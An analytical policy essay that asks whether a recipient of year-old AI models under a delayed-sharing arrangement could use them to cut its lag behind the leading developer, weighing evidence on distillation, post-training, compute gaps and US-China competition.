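# Can a recipient of older AI models use them to catch up faster?

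## What the recipient gets, and how the margin is measured

Delayed sharing of AI models is an idea for keeping a balance of power among the countries and companies that develop AI. The leader, which is the developer with the most capable models, gives each model to a recipient after a fixed wait. The recipient might be a rival company, an allied government or a competing great power. It gets good AI but never the newest, and both sides know roughly how far apart they are. If the wait is twelve months, a model that the leader's staff first use in January 2027 goes to the recipient in January 2028, and a successor first used in July 2027 follows in July 2028.

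Developers use AI models to help build other AI models, by having them write code, produce training material and run experiments. A recipient that uses last year's model this way may end up less than the intended twelve months behind the frontier, the level of the best existing systems.

### Why the size of the gap matters

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, explain why a leader might share technology with a laggard. In their mathematical model, the two compete for a technology whose development is risky for both. The laggard can agree not to pursue one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. No outside authority enforces this bargain, so it lasts only while both sides prefer it to a race. Where winning would bring high rewards, that requires a gap that is neither too large nor too small. A laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to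 stop, while a leader far ahead has little to fear from a race and so little reason to share anything to avoid one. Money would not sustain the bargain in the same way, because the leader could stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to compete. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to start racing again.

An eroded margin therefore threatens the bargain as well as the leader's advantage. A recipient that can cut a twelve-month lag to five may be close enough to the leader to prefer a race, and a leader who foresees this will not sign. The comparison with AI models is imperfect, because Stafford and Trager's laggard gives up a line of research in exchange for what it receives, whereas a recipient of older models might keep developing its own. If anything, continued development would make erosion a larger worry.

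No one seems to have published a proposal for handing frontier models to a rival at a fixed delay, but the arrangement combines several existing ideas. The closest is in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer other countries in AI agreements. It suggests models "1-3 generations behind" the best American ones, but sets no timetable. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) would require labs to publish a miniature of each frontier model, at 0.5 to 5 percent of its size, one to three months after deploying the original. There is also a precedent for delaying the release of a full model. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, over nine months of 2019, starting with less powerful versions, as *Staged release* recounts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats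 that episode as the standard case of using time as a policy tool.

Other writers want to narrow the gap between the models that labs use internally and those that outsiders can use. One of the near-term policies accompanying *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China, would limit this gap, and a critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, approves of that policy. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* goes further, proposing that a lab that deploys a new model internally must also serve it to researchers at other labs, which amounts to a delay of zero.

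The same concern explains why the clock in the example starts at first internal use. A leader that kept a model in-house for four months, then counted twelve months from public release, would be handing over sixteen-month-old models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance, and both risk a common disaster once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. If each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period, mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

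Counting from first use helps only if the recipient can check the date. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) raise a similar doubt about sharing models without delay. They note that copying a model costs almost nothing, but that either country could secretly develop a better one and share an inferior version.

### How developers make a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each fragment of an enormous quantity of text from the fragments before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to raise the scores of the correct fragments. Pretraining a frontier model uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting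 model contains a great deal of knowledge and continues a text well, but it follows instructions unreliably.

Post-training makes the pretrained model useful. Developers fine-tune it on worked examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a checker scores each attempt, for example by testing whether a program runs correctly or an answer is right. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can repeat post-training on the same pretrained model, with new data or better methods, and get a stronger model without paying for pretraining again.

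Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it search the web, run the code it writes, keep notes between sessions, or try a problem twenty times and submit the best attempt. It does not change the model's weights, but the same weights can perform much better with good scaffolding than with none. Each extra attempt uses more computing power, or compute.

A twelve-month-old model reflects twelve-month-old choices at each of these stages, but a recipient with the right kind of access can redo the later stages with current methods. The recipient also gets the result of a first training run that it perhaps could not have afforded.

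### What each form of transfer gives

The most limited form of transfer is access over the internet, usually through an API, which lets the recipient's software send requests to a model on the leader's machines. The recipient gets only the model's answers. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, the provider can still monitor use, filter what the model returns, slow it down, limit the number of copies running in parallel, and cut off access at any time. OpenAI told the US government, in a comment on open weights, that hosting its models has let it keep studying and reducing risks it discovered after launch. But the recipient keeps the answers and can use them as training material. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, without needing the teacher's weights.

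Weights give far more. Whoever holds them can run the model unsupervised, alter it, and continue training it from where the leader stopped. A holder can also modify the model's safeguards directly, as Commey notes, and no provider can recall a copy. *Geopolitical considerations*, by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, lists among the risks of open release that "countries of concern" can use American weights for their own AI research and development. But the recipient still needs compute. Goldstein and Salib observe that the world's best model is useless to a country with no compute to run it, and not much more useful to a country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival.

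The fullest transfer adds the training recipe: the data, code, settings, and ideally a record of what the leader tried and dropped. A recipient with the recipe can change one step and run the training again if it has the compute, while one with only the weights has to guess how the leader made the model.

Know-how can also be shared without the finished model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2040*, wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up to the frontier. This is a forecast in a policy proposal, not a measurement, but it indicates how useful the AI Futures Project thinks know-how is without the finished model. Under an internal model transparency rule, labs would instead share finished models and keep their research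 to themselves.

### Nominal, baseline and effective lag

The *nominal lag* is the arrangement's intended delay, twelve months in the example. The *baseline lag* is how far behind the leader the recipient would be with no sharing. The *effective lag* is how far the recipient's best system trails the leader's after the recipient has built on the shared model. The unit is months of frontier progress, so a recipient with an effective lag of nine months has a system about as capable as the leader's best system nine months ago.

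If a recipient has a baseline lag of eighteen months, a model shared after a twelve-month delay cuts that lag to twelve months. If the recipient's own work on the model then cuts the lag to nine, the leader's margin is three months shorter than the delay it intended and nine months shorter than it would have been without sharing. If the baseline lag is instead seven months, the shared model is weaker than what the recipient already has, and the twelve-month delay no longer determines the gap. The older model can still help, for instance on tasks where the recipient's own system is poor, but any gain starts from a lag of seven months.

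The baseline is hard to determine because a recipient may gain from several other sources even when the leader shares nothing. Commey models the time until an actor obtains an adequate substitute for a model that its developer withholds, which is close to a baseline lag. The sources in that model include independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors.

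The schedule of handovers also complicates the effective lag. In June 2028, the recipient's newest shared model is the one the leader first used in January 2027, so it is seventeen months old even though the leader has kept every promise.

Months are a convenient but ambiguous unit for measuring the margin. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the capability gap (how much better the leader's system is), the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) and the catch-up time (how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped). The effective lag is a calendar lag, and it can diverge from the other two measures.

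Gan's model assumes that AI research speeds up as AI improves. The leader takes about fifteen months to cover the first half of a scale of capability and about three to cover the second, so a gap of half the scale equals fifteen months early on and three later. A follower six months behind needs twelve months to reach a leader who has halted, because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that supply dwindles as the gap closes. If both sides instead pause for two years while their stocks of chips keep growing, the follower could then close the unchanged capability gap in 5.7 months. These figures come from an assumed scenario, but they show that "twelve months behind" can describe very different gaps.

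The measured lag also depends on the task. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI that put open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. A single number for the effective lag averages over tasks whose lags may differ by a year or more.

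### One-off gains and changes in research speed

A shared model can shorten the effective lag in two ways that add up very differently over time.

A *one-off gain* shortens the recipient's lag once. Suppose better post-training makes the shared model as good as one three months newer, so the effective lag falls from twelve months to nine. If the recipient makes the same improvement to every later model it receives, then after three years the lag is still nine months.

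A *change in research speed* is a lasting increase in how fast the recipient makes progress. Suppose the recipient covers ten months of frontier progress in a calendar year, and help from the shared model raises that by 20 percent, to twelve months. After one year, the recipient is two months further along than it would have been without that help. The gain grows to four months after two years and six months after three.

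In these examples, the one-off gain is worth more for the first year and a half, and the change in speed is worth more after that. The comparison assumes that the recipient's extra research accumulates in its own systems and methods, and that the leader's pace stays the same. The second assumption favors the recipient, because the leader uses a newer model in its own research. If that model speeds the leader up by as much or more, the recipient's faster progress may not close the gap.

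### Converting compute into months

Researchers often express one-off improvements as a *compute-equivalent gain*: how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a new post-training method raises a model's test scores as much as five times the training compute would have done, its compute-equivalent gain is five. The unit puts very different techniques on one scale. Turning it into months takes a further step:

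months gained = 12 × log(compute-equivalent gain) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of the frontier's effective compute)

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, and its growth rate is the weak point of the calculation. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, or quadruples in a year. If training compute grew at that rate and nothing else improved, a fivefold gain would equal about fourteen months of growth, enough for a recipient to overtake a leader twelve months ahead. That result is doubtful because the leader's methods improve too. If better methods and more chips together raise effective compute tenfold a year, the same gain equals a little over eight months.

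Other errors can arise before the formula is applied. A method that yields a fivefold gain on mathematics problems may yield almost none on long software projects. Two methods that each yield a threefold gain may fix the same weaknesses, in which case using both yields much less than a ninefold gain. The starting point of the measurement matters most. Researchers may measure a gain against a model with no post-training, but the shared model already includes the leader's post-training. If the leader's post-training gave a fourfold gain over a model with none, and the recipient's gives a fivefold gain, the recipient has added a factor of only 1.25, or a little more than one month of progress at tenfold yearly growth.

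## Three views of how much the margin shrinks

Nobody has shared frontier models on a fixed delay, so nobody has measured how much of the delay a recipient can make up. The closest dispute is about Chinese AI companies, which several American developers accuse of training on the outputs of American models without permission. Some researchers think this training narrows the gap but a difference in compute keeps it from closing. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and several US government agencies think it is a large shortcut. Others, including the AI Futures Project, think how much a recipient gains depends on how much AI research the model can do.

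Almost all of these people are writing about unauthorised copying. Deliberate sharing of older models would help a recipient less in one way and might help more in another. Copiers learn from the newest model they can reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when the company released a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A recipient of a year-old model would be learning from a weaker one. But copiers get only text, through accounts that the provider closes when it finds them, whereas a deliberate transfer might include the weights.

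The two cases also have different starting points. Evidence on copying shows how fast a follower approaches its teacher's level, whereas a recipient has the teacher from the day of the handover. The twelve-month delay already accounts for that, so only progress *beyond* the shared model brings the effective lag below twelve months. An impressive copying result may therefore be useful for estimating the baseline lag but of very little use for estimating the margin that remains after sharing.

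### Compute keeps the gap open

The most developed case for this position is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Such a company can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models. Epoch AI's main point is that none of these closes the gap unless it helps the company with less compute more than the leaders. For example, a new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

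Invention probably favours the leaders. Researchers need compute to test whether a method works at scale, and AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), also bring larger savings in larger training runs. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

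Copying methods helps followers, but the leaders copy too. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with little public information. But even a company that understood a new model's methods on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. A recipient that got the leader's full training recipe and wanted to improve on it would face the same wait.

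Using the leaders' models helps followers more than leaders, because only followers can learn from a model better than their own. Epoch AI's weak guess is that training on a stronger model's outputs shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, without closing it. As a rough illustration, if that factor is three and effective compute grows tenfold a year, a twelve-month gap shrinks to a little over six months.

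Subtracting the other six months from the delay in a sharing arrangement would be a mistake, because the follower gains from having a teacher that is better than any model of its own. After a handover, the shared model may well be the recipient's best model, in which case most of that advantage is gone. The recipient can still use the old model to help train a new one, but the leader can do the same with a newer model. By Epoch AI's test, a recipient short of compute should therefore stay fairly near the intended lag. Epoch AI does allow that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later, with a new method or more chips.

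Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, is also sceptical of large effects. In February 2026 he responded to Anthropic's accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, arguing that the benefits vary greatly by skill. A company with no training process of its own for a skill can improve enormously by copying a model that is good at it. But researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make the student model worse, and learning to use them well is "fundamentally a research problem". Lambert is sure that Chinese developers are innovating on this problem. A recipient without researchers who can work on it would presumably get less out of a shared model.

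His other argument is about reinforcement learning. Most of its compute goes into generating attempts at problems, and a teacher can't supply these because they have to come from the model being trained. A recipient of weights avoids part of this difficulty because it can train the shared model itself, but it still needs the compute to generate the attempts.

Lambert also thinks a shortage of compute is a large part of why companies distil. A company that has money but cannot get enough chips can buy answers generated on the provider's chips. This complicates the ranking of the forms of transfer, because a recipient with few chips might generate more training data through an API than by running the weights itself, unless the leader capped its requests.

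Neither of these writers is defending a frontier model against copiers, but Lambert does have a stake in the rules. His team spent millions of hours of GPU time generating synthetic data for Olmo 3, and he considers training on the output of any model one does not own to be arguably distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) takes a similar view but argues more bluntly that a frontier model's outputs are an excellent way to start training a model to reason, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing them would not hamper Chinese developers massively. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* adds that losing access would set back independent developers most, and large technology companies with plenty of their own data much less. The benefit of a shared model would presumably differ in the same way.

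Sources disagree about the size of the American lead over China and whether compute has preserved it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the lead at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and points out that it shrank while the United States was tightening its controls on chip exports. Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap probably has not changed much, which would explain why the gap in capabilities has not changed much either. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, puts the lead at six to nine months and says the United States has about seven times as much compute.

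### Access to a strong model is a large shortcut

Anthropic writes that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities from another developer's model "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development. A developer that wants its model to operate a computer, for instance, has to discover which kinds of training work, collect the data and pay for the failures. A competitor can instead train its model on the answers of one that already does the job well. Anthropic believes that the rapid advances of the Chinese companies depend "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models.

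A strong model can supply training tasks and grades as well as answers. Anthropic reports that copiers also want tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. This partly answers Lambert's objection, because the student must make its own attempts but another model can write the problems and grade the results. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as a live grader during training, since it was reaching Claude through so many scattered accounts. A recipient with its own copy of the model would not need those accounts.

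Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, comes closest to expressing the shortcut in months. Anthropic puts the current American lead at several months or more. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible by 2028 if the United States and its allies stop the copying as well as the smuggling and offshore rental of American chips. The difference might suggest that access to the models and chips together saves Chinese developers about a year, but Anthropic does not estimate how much of that year comes from each. It also believes the compute gap is widening, which would lengthen the lead even if the copying continued.

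The White House made a similar accusation in April 2026. In a memorandum, NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, who advises the president on science and technology, wrote that foreign groups, mostly in China, were running deliberate campaigns on an industrial scale to extract the capabilities of American models, as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports. But he acknowledged that the copiers cannot replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, he worried that they could release products that *appear* comparable on selected benchmarks for a fraction of the cost. That would hurt American sales but leave much of the real margin in place.

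By September, U.S. officials were using stronger language. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing models. This is a claim about how much the companies rely on distillation, and heavy reliance does not prove a large effect. A company that builds its whole process around a cheap source of data might still manage fairly well with a more expensive one.

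SCSP, an American policy organisation concerned with technological competition, gathers the allegations of distillation in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). It also charts the scores of the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model appeared, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that the chart does not establish a cause, because benchmark scores do not show how much of the Chinese gains came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineers' own work.

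Anthropic has an interest in this view. It sells access to Claude, and Chinese developers compete with it on price. It has also consistently supported export controls on chips. If Chinese companies had caught up by ingenuity alone, their progress would suggest that the controls do not work, and Anthropic uses the copying to argue that they do. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the American investigation of Chinese distillation. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likens the company's policy papers to religious doctrine, overconfident and closed to contrary evidence. Unlike its critics, Anthropic has a record of the copiers' requests. It can tell from that record what they wanted from Claude, but not how much their own models improved.

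tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, come at the problem from another direction. They want American companies to slow frontier development for the sake of safety, so they need to know whether China would catch up in the meantime. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled compute, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers, and the use of American models as aids. Distillation deserves particular attention, in their view, because its influence is plausibly significant and it is comparatively fixable.

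Their division is useful here because a sharing agreement would permit some of the US-derived sources and might end others. Suppose a Chinese company now learns illicitly from American models as soon as they come out. An agreement then gives it year-old weights, while the leader cuts off its access to newer models. The company has exchanged newer models for older ones that it can use without restriction, and its lag could grow. If the leader cannot cut off that access, the company has both, and the delay may matter less than the illicit supply.

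### A boost, but probably not the main cause

Helen Toner takes a position between these two. She leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said in April that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost, but that several other factors are at least as important. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the sole "or even primary" reason they can follow American companies so closely, and says public information does not make clear how significant it is.

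Toner reasons that distillation mostly supplies training data. A developer can use it to speed up or skip some phases of making a model, but still needs algorithms, chips and people who know how to use them. She considers Chinese researchers innovative and thinks it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that they only steal.

Toner's cautious verdict on distillation does not apply to a transfer of weights. She points out that a recipient of weights does not need the world-class team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into the model. A sharing arrangement is meant to provide those savings, though, and the delay already accounts for them. The freedom to modify the model and build on it could still shorten the lag, but Toner does not estimate by how much.

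One of her observations suggests how an older model might be worth a lot. A trade secret about training methods may fit in a single sentence, and researchers take such secrets with them when they change employers. A recipient could therefore retrain last year's model with this year's methods, even though no agreement gave it those methods.

### If the shared model can do AI research

So far the older model has been a source of training material. The recipient might also use it to do some of its research, and people who think this is the decisive issue disagree on which side that would favour.

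In its May paper, Anthropic says that Chinese companies already use American models to accelerate their own research. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, continued access to these models helps them approach parity. The weaker side could also plausibly benefit more, because an AI that does competent research adds a great deal to a recipient with few expert researchers and less to a leader that already employs hundreds.

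But the leader would be using a newer model than the recipient. Epoch AI says frontier companies can run more of the best AIs to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet large, and expected that to change within a few years. The gap in capabilities could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Anthropic makes this argument too, alongside its warning about Chinese use of American models. It says more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, and that this cycle speeds up as models do more of the work.

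Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in compute because research does not divide neatly among many workers. His figure assumes that both sides have equally capable models. Under delayed sharing the recipient's model would be older, so the leader's advantage would be larger. Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down, but he also warns that its lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distillation or theft.

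The AI Futures Project's plan implies that chips would matter more than models. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act, but an agreement between them delays it until 2040. The group recommends this plan, so it has an interest in showing that such an agreement could hold. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who worked on the plan, explains that each government could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were at sites it could audit. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, adds that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. AI research is public in the scenario, so a covert project would have the ideas but too few chips. If Kokotajlo is right, a recipient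 with a capable older model and few chips would fall behind for the same reason.

Both sides could speed up and the gap could still grow. The recipient in the earlier example covers ten months of frontier progress a year, or twelve with the shared model's help. Suppose the leader's newer model raises the leader's own pace by half, from twelve months to eighteen, measured at the old pace. The recipient now falls behind by six months of progress a year. Without the shared model it would have fallen behind by eight, so sharing the model helped, but the gap still widens three times as fast as it did before either side had AI researchers, when it grew by two months a year.

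In that situation the recipient gains more from the handovers than from its own research. Each new model brings it back to twelve months behind, so the leader keeps almost all of its margin. Progress also speeds up, as in Gan's model, so an improvement that was once worth three months to the recipient might later be worth only one. If the recipient's research, with the old model's help, instead outpaced the leader's, its own systems would overtake the models it receives, and the later handovers would be worth little to it.

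At least one Chinese observer, the AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026), thinks the first of these situations has begun. He had watched Chinese models come within a few months of American ones, then saw the gap reopen in the second half of 2026. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), he suspects that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, may now matter more than compute, distillation or engineering efficiency. His evidence is a ranking in which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. But the ranking had just switched to harder tests, and the same Kimi model had come fourth in the world on the previous version. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer. They may only have exposed a gap that already existed, in which case the change is little evidence of self-improvement.

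### Where the views part

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a student model can surpass an older teacher. Lambert points out that this has happened at Anthropic, where the smaller Claude Sonnet was for a time better than Claude Opus. He believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well. Epoch AI treats learning from a stronger model mainly as a way to catch up, and Kratsios thinks the copies fall short of the originals. All three could be right about their own cases. Anthropic's engineers had the teacher's weights, their own data and as many attempts as they wanted, while copiers had only text from an API. A recipient of weights would have access closer to that of Anthropic's engineers, though perhaps not their skill or chips.

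It is also unclear how much an old model can still be improved. A leader often stops working on a model because it has a better one, so a year-old model may have missed a year of new methods. Toner's remarks on building further imply that there is room to improve it. Lambert would answer that someone has to do the research and pay for the reinforcement learning. None of these writers measures how much a recipient could improve a model that its maker has already trained thoroughly.

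The parties disagree about how much the models speed up research and about who benefits. Evidence that an older model helps researchers would not settle the disagreement, because the leader's newer model may help the leader more.

Finally, an older model may add little to what the recipient can already get. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models take to match earlier scores by proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026 he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. On that measure, a twelve-month-old model from the leader would be weaker than an open-weight model that a rival can already use. The recipient may not need the older model as a teacher either. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, observes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to remove the need for Claude or GPT as teachers. Sequoia Capital's *America's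 Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American developer that used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. The essay is one of the few to discuss permitted access, and Sequoia, an investment firm, would like Western developers to have a lawful way to learn from American frontier models as well. A recipient with too few chips could do little with a strong model except run it. The margin is most at risk from a recipient that has the chips to build on an older model and whose own best system is still worse than that model.

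## Can distillation carry a recipient past the older model?

A recipient's simplest use of a year-old model is to train another model on it. This works well for matching the older model cheaply but is a poor way to surpass it, because distillation rewards the student for behaving like the teacher, which the recipient already has. Some students have surpassed their teachers, but in most of those cases the developer had something else to build on, such as a stronger pretrained model or a second teacher with different strengths.

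### Three ways to learn from a teacher

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to every fragment of a word). Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who gave distillation its name in 2015, trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three words can follow. The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The usual measure of the mismatch is

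loss = Σ p(w) × ln[p(w) ÷ q(w)]

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all the possible words. Here it comes to 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.097. The training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce this number, averaged over a great many positions in a great many texts. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

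The second method uses only what the teacher writes. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the student's loss is −ln 0.5, about 0.69, and training raises its probability for that word. One answer doesn't show whether the teacher gives Sydney a higher probability than Melbourne. But if the teacher answers the question a thousand times, it will write Sydney about 200 times and Melbourne about 100, so a student that sees enough answers ends up with the same probabilities as under the first method, though it needs much more text. Nathan Lambert prefers to call this synthetic data. He explains in Interconnects that the first method is impossible through an API, because providers do not expose the information it requires.

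Both methods train the student on the teacher's text, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student attempts a problem, and the teacher then computes the probability it would have given each word of that attempt. The student gives "Sydney" twice the probability that the teacher does, so when the student writes "Sydney", training lowers the probability it gives that word.

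Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found on-policy distillation more efficient than reinforcement learning. Both methods were tested on a model with 8 billion parameters (another name for weights) that had already been trained on a larger model's answers. The model initially scored 55 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. On-policy distillation raised the score to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6 percent and took about ten times as many GPU-hours.

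In practice, the first and third methods need the teacher's weights, unless the leader's API returns probabilities. Training on written answers needs only the teacher's written output, as does a cruder form of scoring in which the teacher marks a whole attempt out of ten. However, the student learns much less from a single mark than from a probability for every word.

A recipient that runs the weights itself can also read all of the teacher's reasoning. Current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this is the best material for teaching another model to reason. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training a competitor. The recipient would therefore have better training material than the companies now copying Claude, though it would come from an older model.

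### Why imitation stops near the teacher

In the example, the teacher gives Sydney a probability of 0.2. A student that matches the teacher perfectly will also answer "Sydney" a fifth of the time, and the loss penalises it for doing so less often. The loss doesn't depend on what the capital of Australia is. Training on the teacher's written answers has the same target, so it has the same limit.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case. In January 2025 the company released the reasoning model along with several smaller models it had trained on R1's outputs. The table gives scores that Epoch AI collected on AIME, MATH (mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

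| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each word. R1 has more than 600 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is a much smaller model.

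Every student scored below R1 on every test, but the gap varied greatly between tests. The smallest student achieved 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME, and on GPQA, where each question has four options, it did little better than guessing. A recipient that judged its copy on an easy benchmark would greatly underestimate how much capability the copy had lost. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could capture the same broad set of capabilities.

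DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes ordinary fine-tuning of these students on about 800,000 written samples, not the access to R1's full probabilities that Epoch AI describes. The students' scores therefore show how well a model can do when trained only on answers that include the reasoning. A recipient with the weights might do better with the other two methods.

In the same paper, DeepSeek also gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model large-scale reinforcement learning, with no answers from R1. It reached 47 percent on AIME, while the student trained on R1's answers reached 72.6 percent. This small model gained far more from copying a strong teacher than from its own trial and error. Yet DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, which is how it had made R1.

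Four months later DeepSeek updated R1 and distilled the new version into the pretrained form of Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. By DeepSeek's figures, this student scored 86 percent on AIME, above the January R1 but below its teacher's 91.4 percent. The student therefore passed a much larger, older model, but it learned from a newer teacher, which a recipient would not have under delayed sharing. It also started from a newer pretrained model than the January students did. Alibaba's own post-training had brought that pretrained model to 76 percent.

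Someone who already holds the older model's weights mainly gets a cheaper model from distillation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained on R1's outputs. The ordinary model scored 10 percent on AIME and the distilled one scored 50.4 percent, more than twice the score of an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama. A recipient could run several copies of the distilled model for the price of running one large model, which might let it get much more work done. But the effective lag depends on the recipient's best system, and a cheaper model does not improve that system.

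Wani and colleagues also report that making a distilled 8-billion-parameter model takes over 2,000 times less compute than training the ordinary version, or 622 GPU-hours against 1.26 million. The comparison is misleading because a developer needs the ordinary model to make the distilled one, so the total is 1.26 million hours plus 622, plus the compute used to train the teacher. The 622 is also rough. It assumes 600 million tokens (word fragments) of training text, which makes it too low if the true number is closer to Epoch AI's estimate of about 4 billion for the original R1 samples. But it also counts all of the teacher's parameters, which makes it too high, because the teacher uses only about one in eighteen at a time. The calculation does show that once the teacher and the ordinary model exist, transferring a skill from one to the other takes almost no additional compute.

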